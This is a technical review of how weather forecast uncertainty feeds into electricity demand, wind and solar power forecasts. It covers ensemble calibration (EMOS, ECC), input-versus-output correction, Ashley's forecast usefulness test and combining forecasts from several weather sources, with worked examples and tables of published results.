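The gain is usually expressed as a reduction in CRPS, which here is 1 − 1,161.87 / 1,625.71, or 28.5%. Most of it comes from including the weather at all, since the raw ensemble achieves a reduction of 24.5% on the same day.

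Perfect weather forecasts would still leave an RMSE of about 1,800 MW. If errors caused by the weather forecast are independent of the model's other errors, they account for a third of the mean squared error on day one with the raw ensemble and 18% with EMOS and ECC. Both shares are below the range that Altalo and Smith give for demand forecasts, although they may have used a different measure. Rooftop solar power probably causes some of the remaining error. National Grid measured demand as flows on the transmission network, so panels on houses appear as lower demand at midday. The number of panels grew rapidly after 2010, but the regression uses one coefficient for cloud cover over the whole training period.

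### How a joint pattern can change the mean

The gain from ECC on day one is surprising, because the demand model is almost entirely linear. For a linear model with weather inputs *T* (temperature), *W* (wind speed) and *C* (cloud cover),

E[*aT* + *bW* + *cC*] = *a*E[*T*] + *b*E[*W*] + *c*E[*C*]

The mean demand depends only on the mean of each variable. Pairing the temperatures with different wind speeds changes the spread of the demand forecasts but leaves their average where it was. ECC can therefore improve the mean forecast only through terms that combine variables non-linearly, and LASSO kept just one, the cooling power of wind. Below 18.3°C, its mean is

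E[√*W* × (18.3 − *T*)] = E[√*W*] × (18.3 − E[*T*]) − Cov(√*W*, *T*)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when windy scenarios tend to be warm and negative when they tend to be cold. For example, let the temperature be 5 or 9°C and the wind speed 4 or 9 m/s, each with equal probability:

| Pattern | Scenarios | Average cooling power |
|---|---|---|
| Windy when mild | 9°C with 9 m/s, 5°C with 4 m/s | 27.25 |
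| Independent | All four combinations | 28.25 |
| Windy when cold | 5°C with 9 m/s, 9°C with 4 m/s | 29.25 |

British winter storms often bring mild air from the Atlantic, so drawing temperature and wind speed independently would tend to overstate cooling power and therefore demand. But the effect is small even in this example, which has far more uncertainty than a normal day-ahead forecast.

A rough calculation suggests that the covariance between temperature and the square root of wind speed is too small to explain the results. ECC lowers the day-ahead RMSE from 2,172 to 1,993 MW, a difference of 179 MW. For that to happen, the two sets of point forecasts must differ by at least 179 MW in root-mean-square terms. If the day-ahead standard deviation is 1°C for temperature and 0.25 for the square root of wind speed (about 1.1 m/s when the wind speed is 5 m/s), the covariance can't exceed their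 product, 0.25. Each unit of cooling power would have to raise demand by at least 179 / 0.25 = 716 MW. At 5°C and 5 m/s, cooling power is about 30, so this one variable would add more than 21,000 MW, over half of typical midday demand.

Sampling doesn't explain the gain either. With 1,000 independent draws, the random error in an average is only about 3% of the standard deviation. The ECC variant's different treatment of the tails also doesn't change the mean much. It lets the outermost slices extend one standard deviation beyond the lowest and highest values, but each of those slices contains only about 2% of the draws.

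The pattern across lead times is also odd. Weather forecasts become less accurate from day one to day six, so their contribution to the demand error should grow. Under the same independence assumption as before, that contribution can be estimated by subtracting the mean squared error with actual weather and taking the square root:

| Weather input | Day 1 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1,263 MW | 1,243 MW |
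| EMOS | 1,207 MW | 1,293 MW |
| EMOS with ECC | 843 MW | 1,152 MW |

Only the version with ECC shows a clear increase. The other two seem to contain an additional error already present on day one. A bias in the average weather could explain this for the raw ensemble, but not for EMOS, which uses the same corrected distributions as the version with ECC. Part of the gain may therefore come from a difference in how the versions were implemented. Phipps and colleagues report a contrary finding on ECC for Swedish wind power, which is another reason not to assume that the British result applies elsewhere.

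### The comparison with a single forecast

None of the five versions uses a single weather forecast, such as the high-resolution run or the ensemble average. The experiment therefore measures the value of calibrating an ensemble and of having weather inputs at all, but not the value of an ensemble compared with the point forecasts National Grid was using.

For this regression, averaging the model's forecasts over the raw ensemble should give almost the same result as running the model once on the ensemble average. At 5°C and 5 m/s, with the day-ahead uncertainty assumed above, the curvature of the square root changes the average cooling power by about 0.2 units, and the covariance changes it by at most 0.25 units. If one unit corresponded to 100 MW of demand, the two forecasts would differ by less than 50 MW. The corner at 18.3°C matters somewhat more in summer. When the temperature forecast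 is exactly at the corner, the two forecasts differ by about 0.9 units, or 90 MW at the same rate.

A forecast from the high-resolution run could differ by more, because that run is a different weather forecast. The run might be better than the raw ensemble on day one and worse on day six.

Running the same regression on three other inputs would fill the gap: the high-resolution run, the raw ensemble average and the EMOS mean for each variable. The third would be especially informative, because if it matched the average over calibrated scenarios, a forecaster who needs only a point forecast could correct the weather forecast and run the demand model once. Taylor and Buizza's neural network is more likely to show a benefit from averaging, since it can represent stronger non-linear effects than a regression with one non-linear term.

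### Model runs and archives

Averaging over scenarios takes one model run per scenario, so Taylor and Buizza's method uses 51 runs instead of one, and the later study uses 1,000. The extra computation is negligible for a regression or a small neural network. Forecasting six lead times on each day of 2017 with 1,000 samples takes about 2.2 million evaluations of a formula with 39 variables, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The extra computation matters more when each run is slow, as with a detailed simulation of a power system.

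The demand model is trained on actual weather, so it needs no archive of forecasts. Calibration with EMOS needs only 30 days of past ensembles and the weather that followed, whereas the German price models needed almost three years of archived forecasts. A fair test needs a longer archive than calibration does, with ensembles for a year or more at every lead time. Ludwig and colleagues had demand data for 2018 but stopped at 2017 because the matching weather data were incomplete. They obtained the ensembles under an academic licence.

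Producing the ensemble used to take so much computing power that only large weather centres could do it. Machine learning has reduced the computation needed. According to Open Climate Fix's *Exploring Ensembles*, GenCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, takes about 8 minutes to generate one 15-day scenario on moderately powerful hardware, and can generate 50 or more in parallel. A conventional ensemble takes many hours on a supercomputer.

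## Swedish wind power: whether to calibrate the inputs or the output

The British demand studies corrected either the weather scenarios or the resulting demand forecasts. Phipps and colleagues tested both approaches for wind power, separately and together, and compared them with no correction. Correcting the power forecasts almost always helped, while correcting only the weather gave mixed results and sometimes made the power forecasts clearly worse.

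### Two bidding zones and two simulated wind farms

Sweden has four bidding zones, areas of the electricity market that can have different prices. Phipps and colleagues forecast the total onshore wind output of the two southern ones, zones 3 and 4, from 3 to 24 hours ahead. Average output was 671 MW in zone 3 and 448 MW in zone 4. They trained the power models on data from 2015–2017 and tested them on data from January 2018 to August 2019.

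Data for individual wind farms are rarely public, so the experiment also includes simulated output for two German farms, one onshore (130 MW) and one offshore (400 MW). This benchmark has one year of training data and eight months of test data.

The three main power models are a linear regression, a random forest of 500 trees and a small neural network. Each uses wind speed, its west–east and south–north components, temperature, air pressure, the power output 24 hours earlier and calendar variables. All three are trained on actual weather rather than past weather forecasts.

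### One forecast through four strategies

Suppose that the actual wind speed will be 8 m/s and the actual output 500 MW. A small ensemble has three members, at 8, 9 and 10 m/s, so its average is 1 m/s too high. The power model is

power = 100 × (wind speed) − 240

which gives 560 MW at 8 m/s, or 60 MW too much. Both errors are the same every day.

| Strategy | Wind speeds used (m/s) | Output of the power model (MW) | Final mean (MW) | Error (MW) |
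|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 8, 9, 10 | 560, 660, 760 | 660 | +160 |
| Weather only | 6.5, 8, 9.5 | 410, 560, 710 | 560 | +60 |
| Power only | 8, 9, 10 | 560, 660, 760 | 500 | 0 |
| Both | 6.5, 8, 9.5 | 410, 560, 710 | 500 | 0 |

Calibrating the weather forecasts moves the average wind speed to the correct 8 m/s and widens the spread, but the power model still overestimates output by 60 MW. Calibrating the power forecasts means comparing past forecasts with actual output and subtracting the average overestimate, 160 MW, from new forecasts. This works regardless of how much of the error came from the wind and how much from the power model.

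Phipps and colleagues use EMOS for both corrections. To correct the power forecast, they re-estimate the EMOS coefficients every day from the previous 40 days of power forecasts and actual output. The corrected forecast is a normal distribution cut off at zero.

Biased power models also occur in practice. According to *Evaluating the Prediction of Wind Power Ramping Events* (2025), operational forecasts for Belgium's offshore wind farms are clearly too high, probably because the forecasting model ignores wakes, the slower air behind each turbine.

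### CRPS for each strategy

The next table averages the published CRPS values over all lead times, in MW.

| Data and model | No calibration | Weather only | Power only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 3, linear regression | 81.8 | 90.2 | 62.4 | 61.7 |
| Zone 3, random forest | 74.6 | 82.5 | 54.1 | 53.6 |
| Zone 3, neural network | 75.2 | 75.0 | 65.0 | 64.2 |
| Zone 4, linear regression | 53.2 | 52.1 | 45.2 | 45.4 |
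| Zone 4, random forest | 43.6 | 43.4 | 41.1 | 40.9 |
| Zone 4, neural network | 53.9 | 68.0 | 48.5 | 50.6 |
| Onshore farm, linear regression | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Onshore farm, random forest | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Onshore farm, neural network | 9.5 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Offshore farm, linear regression | 23.0 | 22.6 | 22.1 | 21.8 |
| Offshore farm, random forest | 23.8 | 23.8 | 22.4 | 23.1 |
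| Offshore farm, neural network | 48.7 | 44.4 | 42.9 | 40.8 |

Wind speed has a truncated normal distribution throughout, except in the "both" results for the neural network in zone 3 and at the onshore farm, which use a gamma distribution.

Calibrating only the power lowers the CRPS in all 12 rows, by 4% to 27%. It doesn't help at every lead time. At the onshore farm 18 hours ahead, for example, it makes the linear regression and the random forest slightly worse.

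Calibrating only the weather inputs lowers the CRPS by 2% to 10% in six rows, changes it by less than 0.5% in three, and raises it by 10% to 26% in the other three, all of which are from the Swedish data.

The results of calibrating both the weather variables and the power differ by at most 6%, in either direction, from those of calibrating only the power. Phipps and colleagues therefore prefer to calibrate only the power, which avoids a separate correction for each weather variable.

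Including weather inputs matters much more than the choice of calibration strategy. In zone 3, 24 hours ahead, the linear regression has a CRPS of 273.5 without weather inputs and 93.3 with the uncorrected ensemble.

### Why better weather can give worse power forecasts

Calibrating the wind forecast can make the power forecast worse if the wind error and the power model's error cancel. In the example, the wind error adds 100 MW. If the power model were 100 MW too low instead of 60 MW too high, the uncorrected power forecast would be exactly right, and calibrating the wind would make it 100 MW too low.

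Something like this may have happened in zone 3. Phipps and colleagues note that the Swedish output data reflect growing capacity, outages and turbine upgrades. A model trained on 2015–2017 would forecast too little power once there were more turbines. If the wind forecasts were too high, as they were at the simulated onshore farm, the two errors would partly offset each other. The 40-day correction of the power forecasts would also adjust to the new capacity within weeks, which could explain why it helped much more in zone 3 than at the simulated farms, whose capacity is fixed. The experiment doesn't test this, but retraining the power models every day on recent data would show how much of the gain comes from up-to-date information.

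Calibrating the weather inputs can also leave the spread of the power forecast too narrow, because running a power model on weather scenarios reflects uncertainty about the weather but not the power model's own errors. If weather errors contribute a standard deviation of 90 MW and the model's independent errors contribute 120 MW, the total is √(90² + 120²) = 150 MW. Even a perfectly calibrated weather ensemble would produce a power distribution with a standard deviation of only 90 MW. In the 12-hour-ahead forecasts for the onshore farm, the power scenarios were almost as badly calibrated after the weather correction as before it.

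Dantas and Browell (2025), in *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting*, measured uncertainty about the weather and about its conversion to power at 73 British wind farms. Conversion uncertainty tended to be larger up to about 48 hours ahead, and weather uncertainty was larger after that. All the Swedish forecasts fall within the first 24 hours, when correcting the weather forecasts can help least. It might help more at longer lead times.

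### The conflicting evidence on joint weather patterns

Phipps and colleagues draw each calibrated weather variable independently. They justify this by writing that ECC, which restores the relationships between variables, had no noticeable effect in an earlier test. But the paper on that test, *Potential of Ensemble Copula Coupling for Wind Power Forecasting* (Phipps, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020), reports only that ECC doesn't improve accuracy when the relationships are weak, and that it doesn't change which strategy is best. Adding ECC did improve the British demand forecasts at every lead time in *Probabilistic load forecasting using post-processed weather ensemble predictions*.

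The two settings differ in several ways:

| | British demand | Swedish wind power |
|---|---|---|
| Weather variables | Temperature, wind speed, cloud cover | Wind speed and its components, temperature, pressure |
| Model | Linear regression with a combined wind and temperature term | Linear regression, random forest, neural network |
| Connection between lead times | Past temperatures affect later demand | Separate model for each lead time |
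| Samples from the calibrated weather | 1,000, grouped by ensemble member | 51, independent |
| Correction of the final forecast | None | In two of the four strategies |

Joint patterns matter most when several variables have effects of similar size. Suppose that wind speed contributes a standard deviation of 100 MW to a power forecast and temperature only 5 MW, with a correlation of 0.5. Ignoring the correlation lowers the calculated total standard deviation from 102.6 to 100.1 MW, or about 2%. If each variable contributes 70.7 MW instead, the calculated total falls from 122.5 to 100 MW, or 18%. Wind power depends mainly on wind speed, while British demand responds to temperature, wind and cloud.

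A final correction also makes the joint pattern less important, because it rescales the spread whatever the cause of the error. The British study had no such step. However, these differences mainly concern the spread, so they don't explain why ECC also improved the British point forecasts. That gain is too large for the nearly linear British model to account for, so it is weak evidence that joint patterns matter for point forecasts. Correcting the demand forecasts themselves, with and without ECC, would be more informative.

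One Swedish result suggests that joint patterns can matter for wind power too. In zone 4, calibrating only the weather inputs raised the neural network's CRPS by 26%. With a gamma distribution for wind speed, the increase was 68%, although the choice of distribution barely affected the other models. Wind speed is determined by its two components, so components of 6 and 8 m/s always give a speed of 10 m/s. Drawing each variable independently can pair those components with a speed of 5 m/s, a combination that never occurs in the training data, and a neural network can respond erratically to such inputs. ECC would prevent most of these combinations, so running the neural network again with ECC would test this explanation.

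### What the CRPS implies about point forecasts

Phipps and colleagues report no RMSE or MAE, and a better CRPS can come entirely from a better spread. But there is a limit to how much the spread can contribute. If forecast errors are normal with standard deviation *s*, the correct distribution has an expected CRPS of *s*/√π, while a single number at its centre has *s*√(2/π). Widening a distribution that is too narrow can therefore lower the CRPS by at most

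1 − 1/√2 = 29%

Calibrating the power forecast lowered the random forest's CRPS by 35% in zone 3 at 18 hours ahead, from 82.0 to 53.4 MW. If the errors were roughly normal, the centre of the forecast must also have become more accurate. The smaller gains of 4% to 16% at the simulated farms and in zone 4 could come from improving the spread alone.

A small part of the gain comes from the scoring. Phipps and colleagues score the uncorrected forecasts as 51 separate values and the calibrated power forecasts as smooth distributions. Even if the 51 values come from the correct distribution, their expected CRPS is about 2% (1/51) higher than that of the distribution itself. The effect is smaller for a narrow ensemble, but it isn't negligible next to a 4% gain.

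Improving the centre of the forecast also doesn't require an ensemble. EMOS sets the centre by regressing actual power on the average power forecast, and a forecaster could apply the same regression to a single plug-in forecast. Like training a model on past weather forecasts instead of actual weather, this corrects for the usual errors in the inputs. The experiment therefore supports correcting the final forecast, but it isn't evidence that a distribution of weather inputs improves the point forecast.

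### Solar power and later wind studies

In *Improving Model Chain Approaches for Probabilistic Solar Energy Forecasting*, Horat, Klerings and Lerch (2024) repeated the four strategies for a solar plant in California. The input is an ensemble of forecasts of solar irradiance (the power of sunlight per unit of area), which a chain of physical formulas converts into forecasts of electricity output. Without calibration, the CRPS was 0.689.

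| Correction method | Irradiance only | Power only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS, the same for all hours | 0.676 | 0.564 | 0.573 |
| EMOS, separate for each hour | 0.651 | 0.305 | 0.306 |
| Neural network that receives the hour | 0.639 | 0.294 | 0.294 |

Calibrating the irradiance forecasts improved their CRPS by up to 25%, but improved the power forecasts by at most 7%. Correcting the power forecasts themselves improved them by up to 57%.

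The difference between the first two rows shows a limit of correcting the output. The uncorrected power forecasts were too high in the morning and too low in the afternoon. A separate correction for each hour can remove these opposite errors, but a single correction for all hours cannot. Similarly, a 40-day wind correction can remove an error that persists for weeks, but not one that changes from day to day for reasons its inputs don't capture.

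Unlike the Swedish experiment, this one includes a point error. Calibrating both stages with the neural network reduced the MAE by 48%, from 0.768 to 0.397 MW. A neural network that predicted power from the weather forecasts without the physical formulas had an MAE of 0.409 MW, so training on forecasts worked almost as well as correcting the output afterwards. The study covers only one plant, and the plant's "actual" output is simulated.

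Mayer, Baran and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods*, tested seven methods for correcting power forecasts, using five years of measured output from seven Hungarian solar plants. Every method improved on the uncorrected ensemble. Following Horat and colleagues, they corrected only the power, so they didn't retest whether to correct the inputs or the output. They note that earlier research on point forecasts of solar power also favoured correcting the power.

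Dantas and Browell's British results for wind are less favourable. Calibrating the power improved the CRPS of offshore forecasts up to three days ahead, but made onshore forecasts slightly worse at those lead times and improved them only at longer ones. Dantas and Browell had already divided each farm's output by its estimated available capacity, so the calibration had no capacity growth to correct. They also didn't update it during the test year, so it couldn't adapt to recent changes. Both facts fit the suggested explanation for the large gains in zone 3.

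The benefit of frequent updates may be small over short periods. *A Hybrid Strategy for Probabilistic Forecasting and Trading of Aggregated Wind-Solar Power* (2025) compares a solar power correction fitted once, to ten days of data, with one refitted as new data arrived. The fixed correction lowered the three reported error scores by 6% to 17%, and refitting lowered them by only another 1% to 2.5%. The test, on data from early 2024, was too short to include the kind of gradual change in capacity that affected the Swedish data.

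## Irish and French electricity demand: limiting the harm from weather forecast errors

The corrections to the Swedish power forecasts mostly removed errors that persist for weeks. Other weather forecast errors average out to zero, so adjusting the average cannot remove them. If these errors are large enough, a demand model is more accurate without the weather forecast. Modellers can limit the harm by weakening the model's response to the forecast, or by combining demand forecasts that use different inputs. Experiments on Irish and French demand used the second method.

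### When an input forecast does harm

Suppose that demand *y* responds to temperature *x* along a straight line:

*y* = β*x* + *u*

Here *u* stands for everything else that affects demand. It averages zero and is independent of both the temperature and its forecast *x̂*. If a modeller knows β and inserts the forecast, the error is β(*x* − *x̂*) + *u*, and the expected squared error is

β² × E[(*x* − *x̂*)²] + Var(*u*)

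If the modeller ignores the forecast and inserts the average temperature, the expected squared error is

β² × Var(*x*) + Var(*u*)

The forecast therefore does harm when its mean squared error exceeds the variance of the temperature. The size of β affects only how much harm it does.

For example, suppose the temperature has a standard deviation of 3°C around its seasonal average, and demand changes by 100 MW per degree. A temperature forecast with an RMSE of 4°C contributes 400 MW to the demand error, while using the seasonal average instead would contribute only 300 MW. Such a forecast can still be unbiased. If it equals the true temperature plus an independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4°C, its standard deviation is 5°C, compared with 3°C for the true temperature.

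The economist Richard Ashley proposed this comparison in *On the Usefulness of Macroeconomic Forecasts as Inputs to Forecasting Models* (1983). According to Allen's *A Note on Forecasting with Econometric Models* (1984), Ashley proved that a forecast that fails the test never improves the downstream forecast. Passing the test does not guarantee an improvement. Ashley's trials suggested that the benefit is doubtful when the mean squared error is more than about 0.7 times the variance.

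Allen applied the test to cranberry yields in Massachusetts, which a growers' cooperative wanted to forecast so that it could lease enough storage. The yield depended partly on temperatures in three months:

| Month | Mean squared error of the forecast | Variance of the temperature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | 13.87 | 14.81 | 0.94 |
| February | 15.71 | 17.19 | 0.91 |
| July | 3.20 | 2.98 | 1.07 |

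July fails the test and February passes it, but using the forecast February temperature still raised the mean squared error of the yield forecast to 60.5, from 57.3 for a model with no temperatures. Using the actual February temperature would have lowered it to 49.9.

A temperature forecast can pass the simple test and still make the demand forecast worse, for two reasons. First, the modeller has to estimate β. If the estimate is 20% too high and the forecast error is independent of the temperature, the threshold for the ratio falls from 1 to 0.67. Second, the demand model's other inputs contain some information about today's temperature. Yesterday's demand, for example, reflects yesterday's temperature. If the temperature varies by 3°C around its seasonal average but only by 2°C around what the other inputs imply, a temperature forecast with an RMSE of 2.5°C passes the simple test but is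 worse than none.

The ratio is also uncertain when it is calculated from a short record. *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (2011) therefore replaces the simple comparison with statistical tests.

Day-ahead temperature forecasts are far more accurate than Allen's monthly ones and normally pass the test easily. The test matters more for long-range weather forecasts and for economic variables.

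### Shrinking the response

Instead of dropping a poor forecast, a modeller can refit the demand model on past forecasts. With enough data, least squares then gives the coefficient

*b* = β × Cov(*x*, *x̂*) / Var(*x̂*)

When the forecast equals the temperature plus an independent error *e*, this becomes

*b* = β × Var(*x*) / (Var(*x*) + Var(*e*))

In the example, the fraction is 9 / (9 + 16) = 0.36, so after a forecast of 10°C above normal, the temperature averages only 3.6°C above normal. Refitting the model accounts for this by shrinking the response from 100 to 36 MW per degree.

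| Temperature input | Response (MW per °C) | Error due to temperature (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, inserted directly | 100 | 400 |
| Seasonal average | 100 | 300 |
| Forecast, after refitting | 36 | 240 |

The expected squared error after refitting is β² × Var(*x*) × (1 − ρ²) + Var(*u*), where ρ is the correlation between the temperature and its forecast. Since ρ² can't be negative, using the forecast can no longer make the expected error larger than leaving temperature out of the model. Even a forecast that fails Ashley's test now reduces the error if it has any correlation with the temperature.

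A reviewer of Allen's paper suggested this approach. Allen had not found it in the literature and thought that, for unbiased forecasts, it would probably give the same result as screening. But in the example, screening discards the forecast entirely, while refitting keeps 36% of the response.

The guarantee holds only in large samples, because estimating an extra coefficient adds error. With Allen's 48 years of data, one more coefficient raises the expected squared error by about 1/48, or 2%. If the February forecasts had roughly the right spread, they explained about 9% of the variance in temperature. Refitting would then have gained about 9% of the 7.4 points gained by using the actual temperature. That is only 1% of the squared error, less than the 2% added by the extra coefficient, so dropping February was probably the right choice.

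Refitting also applies the same response every day. Suppose that half of the days are calm, with a forecast error of 1°C, and half are uncertain, with an error of 4°C. The best single response is 51 MW per degree, but the best responses for the two kinds of day are 90 and 36:

| Response | Calm days: error due to temperature (MW) | Uncertain days (MW) | All days (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 MW per °C every day | 155 | 252 | 209 |
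| 90 or 36 MW per °C | 95 | 240 | 182 |

Knowing the day's uncertainty improves the point forecast here even though demand is a linear function of temperature. In the first section, uncertainty did not move the centre of a linear forecast, but that result assumes the temperature averages 10°C above normal after a forecast of 10°C above normal. A weather service meets that condition if it already moves its forecast towards the seasonal average on uncertain days, and doing so again in the demand model would not improve the demand forecast.

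### Simulated weather errors for Ireland

Demand forecasters often have too few archived weather forecasts to refit a model. For *On the Influence of Weather Forecast Errors in Short-Term Load Forecasting Models*, Fay and Ringwood (2010) had more than a decade of hourly Irish demand and weather readings but very few weather forecasts. According to an earlier conference paper with the same title, by Fay, Ringwood and Condon (2004), the forecast archive covered one month, February 2000.

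Fay and Ringwood therefore simulated forecasts for the entire period by adding artificial errors to the actual weather at Dublin airport. Irish weather comes in from the Atlantic in fronts, and when a forecast misjudges the change that a front brings, the predicted temperature can stay too high or too low for many hours. Errors simulated in previous studies lacked this persistence because they were drawn separately at random for each hour.

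The simulation first finds the turning points in the actual weather, which roughly mark the arrival of fronts. For each stretch between turning points, it draws a level error, which is the average error over the stretch, and a shape error, which determines how much the error varies within it. It then adds a random error for each hour. It draws the errors in temperature, cloud cover, wind speed and wind direction together because they are correlated. The hour-to-hour correlation of the simulated temperature errors was similar to that of the real ones.

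This persistence matters because demand depends on the temperature over many hours. If hourly forecast errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1.5°C, they mostly cancel in a 24-hour average, whose error has a standard deviation of only 1.5/√24 ≈ 0.3°C. If the error stays the same all day, the standard deviation for the average is still 1.5°C. Assuming independent errors would therefore make a demand model look much less sensitive to bad weather forecasts than it is.

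Simulated weather forecasts have an advantage over a long archive of real ones because they give every year the forecast accuracy of 2000. Real forecasts from 1987 would have been worse than those the model would later receive. But one winter month is too little data to represent more than a decade of errors well. Li (2022), in *Short Term Ex-ante Load Forecasting*, warns that simulated forecasts can make the problem simpler and more predictable than it is in practice, and recommends testing with real ones.

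### Four networks and one set of weights

Fay and Ringwood forecast demand on weekdays from January to March. They treated each hour of the day as a separate series, removed its slow trend, and trained four neural networks to predict the remainder:

- one with the remainders of the previous two days and no weather
- one with the temperatures of the current hour and the previous 71 hours
- one with cloud cover, wind speed and wind direction over the same 72 hours
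- one with all of these inputs

All the networks learned from actual weather. Fay and Ringwood give the usual reason, that forecast errors in the training data can bias a model's parameters. In the linear example, that bias is the shrinkage described above, which makes the demand forecast more accurate.

They introduced the weather errors at the next step. The final forecast is a weighted average of the four network forecasts, with weights that add up to 1 and minimise the variance of the combined error. For two networks, A and B, the weight on A is

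*w* = (*V*_B − *C*) / (*V*_A + *V*_B − 2*C*)

where *V*_A and *V*_B are the variances of their errors and *C* is the covariance between them. Suppose that the temperature network, A, has an error variance of 4 with actual weather, that the network without weather has 5, and that the covariance is 3. The temperature network then gets a weight of 2/3. If weather forecast errors raise its variance to 6 and leave the covariance unchanged, its best weight drops to 2/5. The combined error variance is 4.20 with the new weights and 4.56 with the old ones.

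This weighting is another way to shrink the response. In the linear example, combining the plug-in forecast with one that uses the seasonal average gives the plug-in forecast a weight of 9/25 = 0.36, the same factor that refitting produced. But the modeller estimates only three free weights for each hour, rather than all the parameters of a network, so a much shorter archive of weather forecasts could be enough.

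### What the combination gained

With simulated weather forecasts, the combination had a MAPE of 2.15%. The best single network had a MAPE of 2.27% and used no weather inputs, so using any of the other three alone would have been less accurate than leaving the weather out. The combination's error was 5.3% lower than the best network's, and the difference was significant at the 5% level for 23 of the 24 hours. However, the significance test assumes normally distributed errors, and these were not normal because of a few large errors where one winter's data joined the next.

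Fay and Ringwood also set the weights from errors made with actual weather, then gave the networks simulated forecasts. They call the result "significantly worse" but report no significance test for it.

The earlier conference paper makes both results look less secure:

| Forecast | MAPE, actual weather | MAPE, simulated forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No weather | 2.31% | 2.31% |
| Temperature | 2.32% | 2.35% |
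| Other weather | 2.44% | 2.46% |
| All inputs | 2.20% | 2.21% |
| Combination | 2.17% | 2.20% |

In this version, the network with all the inputs was the best single network, and the combination barely beat it. Weather forecast errors raised the MAPE of every network by 0.03 percentage points or less, so weights that ignored those errors could have done little harm. The combination's lead was larger with perfect weather forecasts, when there was no input uncertainty to handle.

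The two versions cover the same country and season, but the later one uses seven years of training data starting in 1990 instead of eleven starting in 1987. It also rescales the training errors to allow for growing demand. The size of the gain evidently depends on these details as well as on how weather errors are treated.

Neither version trains the networks themselves on simulated forecasts. A comparison with networks trained that way would show whether the combination does better than ordinary refitting or is mainly useful when archived forecasts are scarce. The method's weights also reflect the typical size of the weather errors, so they do not adjust to each day's uncertainty.

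### Three weather forecasts for French demand

De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026), in *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, combine demand forecasts that use the same kinds of input from different sources. Their three weather forecasts are Arpège, from the French weather service Météo-France, and ECMWF's high-resolution and ensemble forecasts. The temperature differences between pairs of sources have standard deviations of 0.57 to 0.74°C.

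The demand model adds up separate effects of the calendar, temperature and cloud cover, several of them smooth curves. An algorithm keeps adjusting the strength of each effect as new demand data arrive. De Vilmarest and colleagues fit one such model to each of three weather sources, using that source's forecasts, and then average the three demand forecasts. Because the models are separate, the strength of the weather effects in each one can reflect how accurate its source is, and can change if the source improves.

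The table gives the RMSE of forecasts made 24 hours ahead.

| Demand forecast | 2023 (MW) | 2024 (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Arpège | 1,117 | 1,004 |
| ECMWF high-resolution run | 1,112 | 1,000 |
| ECMWF ensemble | 1,251 | 1,072 |
| Equal weights | 1,097 | 957 |
| Fixed weights, fitted to 2021–22 | 1,085 | 961 |
| Weights updated over time | 1,090 | 958 |
| Weights that depend on temperature | 1,082 | 960 |

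Weighting the sources equally reduced RMSE by 4.3% in 2024 but only 1.3% in 2023, compared with the best single source. The more elaborate weights helped a little in 2023 and not at all in 2024, even though the sources have different strengths. Météo-France's forecasts were more reliable in hot weather and ECMWF's in cold weather, and Météo-France's gave much better demand forecasts a few hours ahead.

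A simple identity explains the difference between the years. For any set of forecasts with equal weights,

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average forecast

Averaging therefore helps more when the forecasts disagree more. Applying the identity to the published RMSEs gives a typical distance of 383 MW in 2023 and 370 MW in 2024, so the sources disagreed by about the same amount in both years. The gain over the best source was smaller in 2023 because the ensemble source's RMSE was 12.5% above the best source's that year, compared with 7.2% in 2024.

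This gain does not require a forecast distribution. Each source supplies one temperature for each hour, and averaging cancels part of their errors, much as averaging the members of one ensemble does. A modeller could also average the temperatures first and run a single demand model. Li describes two studies that did something similar. In the first, merging several temperature forecasts with a neural network gave better demand forecasts than any single source. In the second, merging by neural network sometimes did worse than a single source when the sources' accuracy changed over time, and weighting each source by its recent accuracy was more reliable. De Vilmarest and colleagues do not test whether averaging the temperatures works as well as averaging the demand forecasts.

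### Using the disagreement between sources

Like the spread of an ensemble, the spread of the three demand forecasts is a measure of the day's uncertainty. De Vilmarest and colleagues use it only for the distribution around the point forecast. They assume normally distributed errors whose standard deviation depends on the weather, the calendar and other inputs, to which they add the standard deviation of the three demand forecasts.

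The next table shows how far each step reduced the pinball loss of the outermost quantiles, compared with the model that uses Météo-France alone.

| Distribution | 1% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged forecasts with the demand model's own spread | 13% | 9% |
| Spread that depends on weather and calendar | 18% | 11% |
| Spread that also depends on disagreement | 21% | 17% |

Disagreement between sources was especially useful for the 99% quantile, which matters to a grid operator trying to avoid a shortage. But the normal distribution stays centred on the same averaged forecast, so its median and mean do not change. De Vilmarest and colleagues conclude that the variation between sources helps mainly with the distribution of demand, not its average. They did not test disagreement as an input to the point forecast, so we don't know how much it could contribute there.

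Simply adding it as another term in the regression may achieve little. Driver, Trapani and Urga (2013), in *On the Use of Cross-Sectional Measures of Forecast Uncertainty*, analysed this idea for economic forecasts. In their model, each forecaster has some private information, and a researcher who lacks that information adds the variance among the forecasts as an input. The best coefficient on this variance is proportional to

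E[disagreement × missing information]

If the missing information has a normal distribution, this average is zero and the extra input does not improve the forecast. Reversing the sign of every forecaster's information would move the outcome in the opposite direction but leave the disagreement unchanged, so disagreement alone is no guide to whether to raise or lower the forecast. Disagreement can help when the distribution is lopsided, for example if forecasters disagree most before unusually high outcomes.

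Disagreement could still help adjust the response to temperature. In the earlier example with calm and uncertain days, the model gave the temperature forecast less weight on uncertain days, which also works when errors are normally distributed. For French demand, this would mean adding to the model the product of disagreement and the temperature's deviation from normal. None of the four weighting schemes does anything similar.

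Li tested a related idea on real day-ahead temperature forecasts that an American electricity company had bought. The demand models differed in how many past temperatures they used. Forecasters usually choose among such models by testing them on actual weather. Choosing the model that was most accurate with forecast temperatures reduced the demand error by 2.4% on average, and by 3.1% in the hours when demand is most sensitive to temperature.

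Li then predicted the size of the temperature error in each hour from information such as the time of day and how quickly the forecast temperature was changing, and used this prediction to guide the choice of model. In the hours with the largest predicted temperature errors, the demand error fell by a further 7.4%. Over all the temperature-sensitive hours, it fell by only a further 0.8%. If the model changed only in the hours with the largest predicted errors, those hours accounted for only about a tenth of the total error.

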